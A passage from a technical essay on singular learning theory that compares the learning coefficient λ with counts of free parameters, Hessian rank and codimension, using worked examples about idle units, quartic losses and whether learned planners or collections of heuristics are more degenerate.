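A disagreement on one example in 10,000 can produce such a difference. Suppose the two solutions agree on every other example, and on that one the heuristics assign the right answer three times the probability that the optimizer does. The average difference is then log 3 divided by 10,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ nats.

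As n grows, a given difference in λ offsets a smaller difference in loss per example, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the λ term only with its logarithm. The same gap of 8 in λ offsets 7.4 × 10⁻³ nats per example when n is 10,000, but only 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ when n is a hundred million. The preferred solution can therefore change as data is added. If the heuristics fit better by 0.001 nats per example, the formula favours the optimizer up to about 91,000 examples and the heuristics after that.

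Lau and colleagues therefore warn that a lower λ is evidence of more posterior weight only when the two solutions have the same loss. I think this limits what we can conclude from degeneracy about planners and rules. The route planner and the list of turns make identical moves in the training maze, so their losses can be exactly equal, and λ can then determine which gets more weight. On a messy task like predicting text, the losses of two different algorithms would almost never match to four decimal places, and the one with the lower loss would usually get more weight.

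### When counting gives the right answer

Murfet's ten-parameter model with two idle parameters isn't regular, because its best settings form a two-dimensional surface. But if the loss is quadratic in the other eight parameters, we can drop the idle ones and apply the BIC to the rest, which gives λ = 4 instead of 5.

Lau and colleagues call a model like this minimally singular. The best settings form a smooth set, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leads away from it. A theorem called the Morse–Bott lemma says that we can then choose coordinates in which the excess loss is just a sum of squares,

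K = y₁² + y₂² + … + y_q²

where q is the codimension. The remaining coordinates don't appear at all. So λ = q/2 and m = 1.

This is the case where the counting argument is right about degeneracy. Each truly free direction removes one square from the sum and lowers λ by exactly 1/2, which lowers the free energy by half of log n, or 6.9 nats with a million examples. Counting unused weights ranks solutions of the same network exactly as λ does if every free direction is a single unused weight. When some free directions mix several weights, we have to count directions instead, as Bushnaq suspected.

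Each needed weight in the 40-parameter example adds 1/2 to λ because the example assumes quadratic loss. If the loss rose with the fourth power of a weight, that weight would add only 1/4, and the number of needed weights would no longer determine λ.

The loss can still rise along a flat direction, where the second derivative is zero. For example, w⁴ has zero second derivative at w = 0 but increases on either side. Its learning coefficient λ is 1/4, whereas counting the direction as free would give 0 and counting it as an ordinary parameter would give 1/2.

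*DSLT 1* states that half the number of directions that aren't free is still an upper limit on λ when a solution isn't minimally singular. A solution with many free directions therefore has a low λ, but one with few or none may have a low λ too.

### Coordinates and data

We don't want λ to depend on how we write down the parameters. For example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function. This has caused problems for measures of degeneracy based on the Hessian.

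The learning coefficient doesn't have this problem. Lau and colleagues prove that it is the same after any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near the solution, such a change scales volume by a factor that stays between two positive constants. V(ε) therefore changes only by a factor in that range, which doesn't affect the exponent.

λ can change if we reparameterize the model in a way we can't smoothly undo. Suppose we replace a weight w by u³ and draw u uniformly instead of w. The loss w² becomes u⁶, and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. We can't undo this smoothly at zero, because the cube root has a vertical tangent there. In effect we have built a different model, with far more of its parameter space near w = 0. So λ depends on how a network implements an algorithm, and the same algorithm could have a different λ in another architecture.

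The learning coefficient also depends on the data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* points out that in a regular model the complexity term is (d/2) log n whatever the data look like. In a singular model, the term can change with the data. The model from earlier that predicts y as w₁w₂² times x has λ = 1/4 when the true slope is zero. If the true slope is 1, the best settings lie on the smooth curves where w₁w₂² = 1, and the loss is quadratic across them, so λ = 1/2. Watanabe identifies this dependence as a practical obstacle, since the person fitting the model doesn't know the true distribution.

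Whether a planner or a list of turns has the lower learning coefficient also depends on the data. With the made-up maze numbers and a quadratic loss, the planner has λ = 12 in any maze, while the list has λ = 5 if the training maze has ten turns and λ = 20 if it has 40. Planning in general therefore has no learning coefficient, and any comparison with a collection of heuristics has to specify both the network and the data.

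## Where does counting free parameters give the wrong answer?

Counting free directions gives the exact learning coefficient for a minimally singular model. In general, though, "free parameters" can mean at least three things, which can give different counts for the same solution.

### Three ways to count

- **Unused parameters** are weights that we can change one at a time, holding the others fixed, without changing the loss.
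- **Flat directions** are directions in which the loss has zero second derivative. They may mix many weights.
- **The dimension of the solution set** is the number of independent ways to move while keeping the loss exactly at its minimum.

Each of these ways of counting free parameters has a counterpart that counts what the solution uses: the number of weights that can't change alone, the rank of the Hessian, and the codimension. The matching quantity for the learning coefficient λ is 2λ, because an ordinary parameter adds 1/2 to λ.

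The table compares the four numbers for five losses with two parameters each. The solution is at the origin, except in the second row, where it is any point with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

| Excess loss | Weights that can't change alone | Hessian rank | Codimension | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
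| (w₁² + w₂²)⁴ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the trough runs diagonally. Raising w₁ by 0.1 increases the loss, but lowering w₂ by the same amount cancels the increase. The solution uses both weights but is exactly as degenerate as the one in the first row, which is the problem Bushnaq raised.

Counting unused weights can instead overstate degeneracy, as it does for the loss w₁²w₂². At the origin, either weight can take any value while the other stays at zero, so both count as unused. But they can't vary freely together, since moving both to 0.1 raises the loss to 10⁻⁴. The same thing happens in a real network when a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Making either set nonzero alone has no effect, but making both nonzero lets the unit affect the output.

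In the third and fifth rows, the loss rises along some directions in which its second derivative is zero. The Hessian rank leaves these directions out and the codimension counts them in full, so neither equals 2λ.

### Upper and lower limits on λ

In every row, 2λ is at least the Hessian rank and at most the codimension. This holds in general:

half the Hessian rank ≤ λ ≤ half the codimension

For the upper limit, let q be the codimension of the solution set. The excess loss and its slope are zero everywhere on the set, so near the set the excess loss is at most some constant C times the squared distance from it. Every setting within √(ε/C) of the set therefore has excess loss below ε. These settings form a tube with a q-dimensional cross-section, whose volume is proportional to ε^(q/2). The low-loss region contains this tube, so the exponent of the region's volume can't be greater than q/2.

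For the lower limit, let r be the Hessian rank, and rotate the axes so that r of them span the curved directions.

1. Fix all the other coordinates. This leaves an r-dimensional slice, in which the loss curves upwards at some minimum rate c, provided we stay close to the solution.
2. Take two settings in the slice that both have excess loss below ε, a distance s apart. Because of the curvature, the loss at their midpoint is at least cs²/8 below ε.
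3. Excess loss can't be negative, so s² is at most 8ε/c.
4. The low-loss part of each slice is therefore no wider than a multiple of √ε, and its volume is at most a multiple of ε^(r/2). Adding up the slices doesn't change the power, so λ is at least r/2.

In the minimally singular case, the rank equals the codimension and λ is half of either. Continuous symmetries of the network help close the gap between the rank and the codimension, because each independent symmetry adds a dimension to the solution set and so lowers the codimension by one.

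Many of the cases in between also have a simple answer. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, considered isolated solutions with *d* parameters and *r* curved directions. If the loss rises with the power 2*m* in all the remaining directions, then under some conditions on the model

2λ = r + (d − r)/m

Each curved direction counts as one parameter, and each other direction counts as 1/*m* of a parameter. The third row of the table has *d* = 2, *r* = 1 and *m* = 2, so the total is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5.

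One of Kurumadani's examples is a statistical model with the same leading behaviour. We pick one of two coins with equal probability, toss it twice and record only the number of heads. The first coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + θ₁ − θ₂, and the second with probability 1/2 + θ₂. If the data come from a fair coin, changing θ₁ shifts the average chance of heads, and the loss rises quadratically. Changing θ₂ biases one coin towards heads and the other equally towards tails, which leaves the average unchanged, so the loss rises only with the fourth power of θ₂. The model has two parameters and only one correct setting, but it behaves as if it had one and a half parameters.

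### A point with more volume than a line

Counting can also put two solutions in the wrong order. Lau and colleagues constructed a two-parameter model with the excess loss

K = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴

The loss is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin, an isolated point. On the line, w₂ can take any value, so a solution there has one free parameter. At the origin, any small change to either weight raises the loss. The codimension is 1 on the line and 2 at the origin, which suggests that the line is more degenerate.

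Near the line, the second factor is about (1 + w₂²)⁴ and stays well above zero, so the loss is quadratic in w₁ − 1 and λ = 1/2. Near the origin, the first factor is about 1, so the loss is roughly the eighth power of the distance. The low-loss settings fill a disc of radius ε^(1/8) and area πε^(1/4). This gives λ = 1/4, so the isolated point is more degenerate than the line.

At ε = 10⁻⁸, the disc has a radius of 0.1 and an area of about 0.031. The strip around the line is at most 0.0002 wide, so a unit length of it has an area of at most about 0.0002. The strip gets narrower as w₂ grows, and its total area over the whole infinite line is π√ε, or about 0.0003, a hundredth of the area of the disc around the point.

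The gap widens as the tolerance ε shrinks. Cutting ε by another factor of 100 makes the strip ten times smaller but the disc only about three times smaller. With a uniform prior and a million examples, a Bayesian learner would give the neighbourhood of the point about 32 times as much weight as the whole line.

Lau and colleagues also checked this numerically. They generated 1,000 examples from the model, estimated λ at the point and on the line by sampling nearby settings, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates clustered around the true values, and the average estimate was lower at the point than on the line.

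The Hessian rank orders the solutions correctly in this example, since it is 0 at the point and 1 on the line, but it fails in others. In a model with three parameters, the loss w₁² has rank 1 and λ = 1/2, while w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has rank 0 and λ = 3/4. The second solution looks more degenerate by rank, although its low-loss volume shrinks faster as the loss threshold falls. So neither the number of free parameters nor the Hessian rank ranks solutions reliably unless we also know how the loss rises along the flat directions.

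### When the network needs every unit

Some networks have no such complications, and counting works once we subtract the right things.

A linear network, whose units just add up their weighted inputs, is the simplest case. With 100 inputs, 200 hidden units and 100 outputs, it has 40,000 weights. At a typical solution, no weight can change alone without changing the output. But the output depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, which has only 10,000 entries.

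Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derived exact rank formulas for linear networks of any depth. They treated the rank as a measure of the effective number of parameters. For a network with *s* inputs, *t* outputs and smallest layer width *q* (counting the input and output layers), the part of the Hessian that remains at a perfect fit has rank

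q(s + t − q)

provided the inputs vary in every direction and each weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows. In the example *q* is 100, so the rank is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The codimension is the same, and λ is therefore exactly 5,000. Half the number of weights would have given 20,000.

*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* extends this kind of count to polynomial networks, which are nonlinear networks whose hidden units raise their weighted input to a fixed power. Each hidden unit contributes one continuous symmetry, because rescaling its incoming weights can be offset by rescaling its outgoing ones. The note proves that if the first derivatives of the network's function have full rank at every solution, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the number of symmetries. For example, a network with three inputs, two hidden units that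 cube their weighted input and one output has eight weights and two symmetries. When the target function needs both hidden units, λ = (8 − 2)/2 = 3.

The full-rank condition holds in two families of networks if no smaller network can compute the target function or get arbitrarily close to it. The first family has one hidden layer, no wider than the input and no narrower than the output, and a power of at least three. The second family is deep networks with a very high power. For these, the note relies on a theorem that Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, which says that the rank drops exactly when some hidden unit is inactive or redundant. A unit is inactive if all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights are zero, and redundant if its incoming weights are proportional to those of another unit in its layer.

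The theorem requires a power above 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), where *D* is the largest width and *L* is the number of weight matrices. Even with two weight matrices and a width of ten, the power must exceed 810. The deep version therefore covers no network that anyone would train, though the result for one hidden layer needs only a cubic.

The note also gives an example in which a network can compute the same function with three unrelated families of weights. λ is still 4, half the count, because extra families change only the constant in the volume law. Having many different collections of heuristics therefore doesn't lower the λ of any single one.

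If the rank drops at a solution that uses every unit, the count is always too high. Along a newly flat direction, the loss can't rise as the cube of distance, because it would then be negative on one side of the solution. It must rise as the fourth power or more slowly, so the direction adds at most 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2.

Counting seemed to fail much more badly in one early experiment. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) called 2λ the only geometrically meaningful count of effective parameters and noted that it need not be a whole number. They then studied a network with two inputs, one output and five hidden ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The network had 21 parameters and five scaling symmetries. Subtracting the symmetries leaves 16 effective parameters, which predicts λ = 8, but they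 estimated λ at 0.56 from 1,000 examples. They concluded that the loss near the solutions isn't quadratic.

The estimate is probably wrong. The target function used all five units, and each switched on across a different line in the input plane, so the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its 21 parameters span a 16-dimensional space. The Hessian rank is therefore 16, which equals the codimension, so the two bounds on λ are both 8. The sampling may not have explored the parameter space properly, or 1,000 examples may be too few for the limiting law to apply. The ReLU's sharp corner is unlikely to be the cause, since Murfet and colleagues got almost the same estimate with a smooth approximation to the ReLU.

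### What idle units cost

All these exact counts exclude solutions that leave units idle, which are the solutions the counting argument is about. As in the narrow-teacher theorem, the idle units must still contribute nothing to the output, and this constraint somewhat reduces the volume of such solutions.

One hidden unit takes in a number x and outputs a·tanh(bx), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that passes through the origin. If the rest of the network already fits the target function, this unit must output zero, so a or b must be zero. Near a = b = 0, the loss behaves like a²b², which has λ = 1/2. The idle unit therefore adds as much to λ as one ordinary parameter.

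Two idle units cost less than twice as much, because they can cancel each other. For small b, tanh(bx) is bx − b³x³/3 plus smaller terms, so their combined output is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x − (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)x³/3 + …

Consider a solution where both incoming weights are zero and the outgoing weights are a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2. Moving b₁ to 0.1 alone would produce an output of about 0.1x. But if b₂ moves to −0.05 at the same time, the first term vanishes and only about −0.00025x³ is left. The loss depends on the square of the output, so it rises with the sixth power along this path. In suitable coordinates

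K = u² + c·v⁶

where u is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, v measures the distance along the cancelling path, and c is a positive constant. The same form holds for any two nonzero outgoing weights of different size. So λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the two units were free, they would add nothing. The Hessian rank is 1, which would give 1/2, and the codimension is 2, which would give 1.

For any number H of idle units with one input and one output, the learning coefficient is

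λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2)

where k is the whole part of √H. This is a special case of an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer by Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, who notes that with one input the bound equals the exact value Aoyagi had found in 2009.

| Idle units | λ | Half the codimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
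| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 5,000 |

When H is a perfect square, λ is exactly √H/2, so the cost per unit keeps falling. The hundred-and-first idle unit adds only 1/42.

Kurumadani explains the bound as a shopping problem. With H idle units, we have a budget of H, and a shop sells one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5 and so on. We buy the cheapest items first, and 2λ is the number of items we buy, counting fractions. A budget of 2 buys the first item and a third of the second, so 2λ = 4/3. A budget of 100 buys exactly ten items, because 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, so 2λ = 10.

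The prices are the powers in the expansion of tanh. For the units to be silent, the terms in x, x³, x⁵ and so on must all be small. A rough calculation for 100 idle units shows why only ten of these conditions end up counting:

1. Let all 100 incoming weights have size at most t, where t = ε^(1/42). This shrinks the volume by a factor of t¹⁰⁰.
2. The terms from x²¹ onwards are now of order √ε or less, so the loss they cause is of order ε at most. They need no further adjustment.
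3. The ten terms from x to x¹⁹ still have to be small. Each one restricts the outgoing weights in one direction, by factors of √ε/t, √ε/t³ and so on up to √ε/t¹⁹.
4. The product of these ten factors is ε⁵/t¹⁰⁰. Multiplying by t¹⁰⁰ from the first step leaves ε⁵, so λ is at most 5.

This is a limiting value, and ε may have to be extremely small to get close to it. For t to be as small as 0.1, ε would have to be 10⁻⁴².

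A spare unit can add even less to the learning coefficient if it copies a working one. Suppose the target is a single tanh unit and the network has two. The working unit's two weights contribute 1, and the second unit adds 1/2 if we switch it off. Alternatively, we could give both units the same incoming weight and split the outgoing weight between them. If we then move the two incoming weights apart while keeping their weighted average fixed, the output changes only at second order and the loss rises with the fourth power of the separation. The spare unit therefore adds only 1/4, for a total of 5/4. According to Kurumadani, with tanh units, one input and one output, copying gives a learning coefficient no higher than switching off for up to nine spare units. With more than nine, setting their weights to zero gives a lower coefficient.

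The 2026 bound also covers networks with several inputs and outputs and a wide range of smooth activation functions, including swish, which resembles the ReLU. Each needed unit adds 1/2 to the bound for every weight attached to it, and the idle units add the result of a similar optimization problem. With several inputs, the learning coefficient can be lower than the bound. In a linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs that must output zero, the bound is 50 and the exact value is 37.5. Half the codimension happens to equal the exact value here, although the Hessian is zero when all the weights are zero.

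The counting argument depends more on the order of the solutions than on their exact learning coefficients, λ. In a tanh network with one input, one output and 110 hidden units, a solution that needs ten hidden units has λ = 10 + 5 = 15, and one that needs 46 has λ = 46 + 4 = 50, a gap of 35. The informal assumption that idle units add nothing to λ gives 10 and 46, a gap of 36. Half the codimension, a more careful count, gives 60 and 78, a gap of only 18.

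In this family, a solution that needs fewer units always has the lower learning coefficient. Each additional needed unit adds 1 to λ, while having one fewer idle unit lowers λ by at most 1/2. This assumes the loss is quadratic in the weights of the needed units.

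## Can heuristics that use every parameter be more degenerate than an optimizer that uses fewer?

If we assume quadratic loss for the optimizer but not for the heuristics, the heuristics in the 40-parameter network can use every parameter and still have the lower learning coefficient. To show this, we need the earlier rules for sums and products and a third rule for shared parameters.

### Three rules for combining parts

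When two parts have separate parameters and their losses add, their λ values add. A setting with excess loss K₁ + K₂ gets a posterior weight proportional to e^(−nK₁) × e^(−nK₂), so the total weight of the region is the product of the two parts' total weights. Leaving out logarithms, these totals shrink like n^(−λ₁) and n^(−λ₂), so their product shrinks like n^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)). *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives this proof and shows that the combined multiplicity is m₁ + m₂ − 1.

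When the losses multiply instead, the combined λ is the smaller of the two. The losses multiply when the error is the product of the two parts' errors, so that the output is wrong only if both parts are wrong. The proof uses the fact that λ is the smallest power s at which the integral of 1/Kˢ over a small ball around the solution becomes infinite. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, takes this as the definition of λ, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. If K = K₁K₂, the integral splits into a product of two integrals, one for each part. The product becomes infinite as soon as one of them does, which happens at the smaller λ. If the two λs are equal, the multiplicities add.

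The third rule covers parameters that must serve a new context too. Suppose the solution also fits the new context, so that small changes can't reduce the loss there. The new context then adds an excess loss that is zero at the solution and never negative nearby. This can remove settings from the low-loss region but can't add any, so the region's volume can't grow at any threshold, and λ can only rise or stay the same. Averaging the loss over contexts multiplies each context's loss by its frequency, but constant factors don't affect λ.

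### Ten heuristics with quartic loss

If the loss is quadratic in every parameter a solution uses, the optimizer in the 40-parameter network has λ = 12 and the heuristics have λ = 20, so counting free parameters correctly identifies the optimizer as more degenerate.

Now suppose the collection consists of ten heuristics with four parameters each, and the excess loss of each one is

(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)²

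This loss rises with the fourth power of the distance from the solution. Settings with loss below ε fill a four-dimensional ball of radius ε^(1/4), whose volume is proportional to ε. Each heuristic therefore has λ = 1 instead of 2, and the ten together have λ = 10, while the optimizer's λ is still 12.

A Bayesian learner with n examples would now favour the heuristics over the optimizer by a factor of about n², times a constant. The constant is about 1/7,000 if the weights start out uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the losses have no extra coefficients. With a million examples, the factor is then about 10⁸, rather than the 10¹² that n² alone would give.

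These heuristics use every parameter. Moving any one weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0001, and no combination of changes keeps it at zero, because the solution is an isolated point. The optimizer has 16 weights that can take any value, but its λ is still higher because those free weights lower λ less than the heuristics' quartic loss does.

The exact form of the loss isn't essential. Jaudon proves that λ is at most d/p for a loss with d parameters and no terms below order p. Any 40-parameter solution whose loss starts at fourth order therefore has a λ of at most 10, so the ten heuristics above are as weakly degenerate as such a solution can be.

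But the heuristics have a lower λ than the optimizer only if nearly all of them are this flat. A four-parameter heuristic adds 2 to λ if it is quadratic and 1 if it is quartic, so eight quartic and two quadratic heuristics give a total of 12, the same as the optimizer. If fewer than eight are quartic, the optimizer has the lower λ. In general, λ is the number of needed parameters times their average contribution. The heuristics here use 40 parameters and the optimizer uses 24, so the heuristics have the lower λ only if their average contribution per parameter is less than 60% of the optimizer's.

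We picked these losses by hand to get a reversal. They prove that a reversal is possible but give no evidence about how often training would produce one.

The total of 10 also assumes that the heuristics share no parameters, although some mechanism must select which heuristic handles each input. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) analyses programs that classify their input and then follow one of two separate paths. In its model, the second derivative of the loss with respect to any two parameters from different paths is zero. The classifying parameters can interact with both paths, so the simple sum may not hold once they vary too.

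### Flatness from redundancy

Murfet and Troiani also describe one way that a quartic loss could arise. They studied programs running on a simulated computer that sometimes misreads the program's code. The model's parameters are the probabilities of the possible misreadings. If a program still gives the right answer after any C misreadings, they proved that

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

where d is the number of misreadings the model allows. A program that tolerates no errors gets the usual limit of d/2, while one that tolerates any single error gets d/4, the same cost per parameter as the quartic heuristics. At least two misreadings must happen together to make its output wrong. The chance of this is a second-order quantity in the error probabilities, and the loss grows with its square, so it starts at fourth order.

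Some of this tolerance appears in programs that nobody designed to correct errors. One example program checks whether a string contains the letter A, and has 30 possible kinds of misreading. On strings of one or two letters, 24 of the 30 never change the answer when only one occurs. If only those 24 can occur, λ is at most 6, whereas half the number of parameters is 12. The program tolerates these misreadings partly because some of its code handles situations that don't arise on these inputs.

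The bound applies only to the misreadings that the model allows. An error in the program's final write can't be corrected, because no step follows it. Murfet and Troiani also warn that extra code for correcting errors can affect λ, and that a majority vote may help only if errors can't affect the vote.

Copying a rule flattens its loss but raises λ, even with a perfect vote. A rule with p parameters and quadratic loss has λ = p/2. If three copies vote, the output is wrong only when at least two are wrong, so the loss becomes quartic. Each parameter then contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2, but there are 3p of them, so λ rises to 3p/4.

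A pair of heuristics can be more degenerate if either one is enough to get the right answer. By the rule for products, the pair's λ is the smaller of the two heuristics' λs, so a backup with the same λ adds nothing to the total. If we arrange ten quadratic heuristics with four parameters each into five such pairs, the total λ is 10, again below the optimizer's 12.

But this isn't a strong objection to counting. If we deleted the backup heuristic from each pair, the rest would do the same job with 20 parameters, fewer than the optimizer's 24, and counting would give the right order. A reversal like the one with quartic heuristics is a stronger objection when the collection has no smaller version that works as well.

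### What would move λ in a real network?

If two rules overlap, adding to the same output on the same inputs, we can strengthen one and weaken the other without changing the result. This creates a free direction, along which the loss doesn't change at all.

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how many free directions such overlaps create. Suppose one unit's output always equals the sum of two others' outputs on the training data, and the next layer has 50 units. For each of those 50 units, we can shift some weight from the first unit to the other two without changing the network's outputs on that data. That gives 50 free directions even though every weight is in use, which would lower λ by 25 if the loss would otherwise have been quadratic along them.

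Overlap on the output side is less reliable. If changes to two units affect the network's final output in the same proportions, the loss has zero second derivative along some directions, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that it may still rise along them through higher-order terms.

A third source of freedom is ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same training examples. Each such pair gives two extra free directions, provided the units receive independent signals, because we can mix the two units and undo the mixing in the next layer. Four units that always switch on together form six pairs, so they give 12. I expect this to help specialised rules more than a planner, since the units that implement one rule would tend to switch on together whenever that rule applies. In the same paper, Bushnaq and colleagues give a heuristic argument that modular networks, which consist of fairly separate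 parts, are likely to be more degenerate.

Rules can also compensate at second order. Changing two signs in the quartic loss gives (w₁² + w₂² − w₃² − w₄²)². Moving any one weight still raises the loss as the fourth power of the change, so all four count as used. But we can now offset a change in w₁ with an equal change in w₃. The block therefore has both free directions and higher-order flatness, and its λ falls from 1 to 1/2. Ten such heuristics would have a total λ of 5.

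Leftover units, however, slightly raise the optimizer's λ. They have free directions and higher-order flatness, but they must add nothing to the network's output. Suppose the optimizer's 24 needed weights belong to 12 tanh units with one input and one output, and its other 16 weights belong to eight units that are switched off. By the formula for idle units, these eight add 1.4, so the optimizer's λ is 13.4 instead of 12. That is still well below the λ of the quadratic heuristics, but further above that of the quartic ones. A collection of heuristics that uses every unit doesn't have this increase.

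A planner also uses the same mechanism on many inputs, so many contexts constrain it. By the third rule, these constraints can remove free directions and higher-order flatness but can't create them. Suppose a mechanism has four parameters, and each context fixes one combination of them with quadratic loss. One context gives λ = 1/2 and four independent ones give λ = 2. Further contexts don't raise λ, because it can't exceed half the number of parameters. A separate heuristic for each context would give a total λ of 5 for ten contexts and 500 for a thousand. I think this limit on the λ of a shared mechanism is the best reason to expect an optimizer to have the lower λ in a varied environment.

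With only a few contexts, however, sharing can make a solution less degenerate. Suppose the mechanism's error is w₁ in one context and w₁ − (w₂² + w₃² + w₄²) in another, and the loss is the squared error. Each context alone has λ = 1/2, so two separate copies of the mechanism would have a total of 1. If one copy serves both contexts, the first forces w₁ to stay near zero, and w₁ can no longer cancel changes in the other three weights. The combined loss then behaves like

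w₁² + (w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)²

which has λ = 1/2 + 3/4 = 5/4. A shared mechanism with four parameters is therefore less degenerate than two separate ones with eight. Jaudon gives an example of the underlying effect, in which fixing one variable raises λ. The corresponding quantity for complex numbers never rises in this way. If each new context adds another separate copy with λ = 1/2, sharing becomes cheaper by the fifth context at the latest, when the copies total 2.5 and the shared mechanism still can't exceed 2.

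Researchers can study such effects one component at a time, using a version of λ introduced in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) that can be measured on any chosen data distribution. The paper applies it mainly to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text. In small transformers, the values for different heads started out similar and diverged during training, with distinct patterns for different types of head. A similar measurement on a planner could show which contexts constrain which of its parts.

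### When the optimizer is the degenerate one

So far only the heuristics have had a quartic loss, but an optimizer could have one too. If its 24 parameters formed six quartic blocks of four, its λ would be 6. The table compares the four combinations and omits constant factors.

| | Quadratic heuristics (λ = 20) | Quartic heuristics (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic optimizer (λ = 12) | Optimizer favoured by n⁸ | Heuristics favoured by n² |
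| Quartic optimizer (λ = 6) | Optimizer favoured by n¹⁴ | Optimizer favoured by n⁴ |

Counting free parameters predicts a factor of n⁸ in every case. When only the optimizer is quartic, counting greatly understates the optimizer's advantage. When both are quartic, counting ranks the two solutions correctly but overstates the gap.

A planner's parts could be degenerate. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a network has fewer effective parameters when its layers carry fewer independent signals. A planner might need only a few, such as the current position and the direction of the goal, while a large collection of rules might need one for each rule. For example, 10,000 weights connect a layer of 100 units to another layer of 100. If the first layer's outputs span only ten dimensions on the training data, the weights can change in 9,000 independent directions without affecting the network's output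 on that data. If the outputs span 40, the number falls to 6,000. Every weight may still affect the output in both cases, so counting unused weights could miss this difference entirely.

Search could also add tolerance to changes in the weights. A planner that picks the highest-scoring route makes the same choice unless errors in the scores change which route ranks first. If the network's output depends only on that choice, the weights that compute the scores can vary freely within a small range. This is a guess about how a learned planner might work, and collections of heuristics with thresholds would have similar freedom.

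### What must we know about a solution?

Knowing how many parameters each solution uses isn't enough to rank them by λ. We also need to know how quickly the loss rises as each parameter changes, and which changes can cancel one another. This depends on which parts of the solution share parameters and on which inputs each part is active. As before, the comparison must also specify the network and the data, and the two solutions must have almost equal losses.

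It also isn't always clear which algorithm a measured λ describes. If a network doesn't have the lowest possible loss, a nearby parameter setting can do better on some inputs and worse on others, and so have the same average loss while computing a different function. Such settings add to the low-loss volume around a planner even if they no longer implement planning. Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing the training loss with the average squared difference from the original network's outputs on the training data. Only settings that give the same outputs on that data then have zero loss, and λ is at least as high as before. This loss still wouldn't distinguish a planner from a list of turns that agrees with it on every training maze.

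## What changes when the amount of data is finite?

The learning coefficient λ is the exponent that describes how low-loss volume shrinks as the allowed loss approaches zero. For a Bayesian learner, this limit corresponds to a huge number of examples. With less data, the constant c in the volume law matters too, and in a quadratic bowl c depends on how steeply the loss rises. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call this curvature less significant than the exponent, but add that it can tell minima apart when the exponent can't. The exponent does matter more with enough data, but if one bowl is much steeper than the other, the amount needed can be more than anyone has.

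### The exponent at a given tolerance

On a plot of log V(ε) against log ε, a pure power law is a straight line with slope λ. For most losses the line bends, so its slope depends on ε, and we can call the slope at a particular ε the finite-resolution exponent. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) defines λ as the limit of this slope as ε goes to zero.

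Take a loss with one steep and one shallow direction,

K = 50w₁² + 0.005w₂²

where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The curvature (the second derivative) is 100 along w₁ and 0.01 along w₂.

| Allowed loss ε | Finite-resolution exponent |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 0.005 or less | 1 |

At ε = 100, every setting in the square is good enough. At ε = 1, only w₁ has to be accurate, because w₂ adds at most 0.005 to the loss anywhere in the square. Below ε = 0.005, both weights matter, and the exponent reaches its limit, λ = 1. Someone who measured the slope at ε = 0.05 would conclude that the model had one effective parameter. A Bayesian learner has a tolerance of about 1/n, so it needs a few hundred examples before w₂ makes much difference.

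The same thing happens with higher-order flatness. The loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² has λ = 1/2, but its exponent stays near 1/4 until ε approaches 10⁻⁸. Heuristics with this nearly quartic loss would therefore behave like the quartic ones above on any dataset much smaller than 100 million examples.

### A steep optimizer and shallow heuristics

To compare two solutions at a given n, we need their total free energy. Suppose moving a weight a distance w from its best value adds ½hw² to the loss, where h is the curvature. Suppose also that the prior for each weight is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on the best value. Averaging e^(−nhw²/2) over the prior gives 1/√(1 + nh), so each weight costs

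½ log(1 + nh)

nats of free energy. A weight with nh far below 1 is almost free. Once nh is large, the cost is close to ½ log n + ½ log h, the BIC penalty plus a constant for steepness. The curvature only has meaning relative to the prior: h = 100 with a standard deviation of 1 costs the same as h = 1 with a standard deviation of 10.

Now suppose the optimizer uses 24 weights with h = 100 and the heuristics use 40 weights with h = 0.01. Each optimizer weight affects every input, while each heuristic weight matters on only one input in 10,000. Because the loss is an average over inputs, the heuristic weights have a ten-thousandth of the curvature. Both solutions fit the data equally well, and unused weights don't affect the loss.

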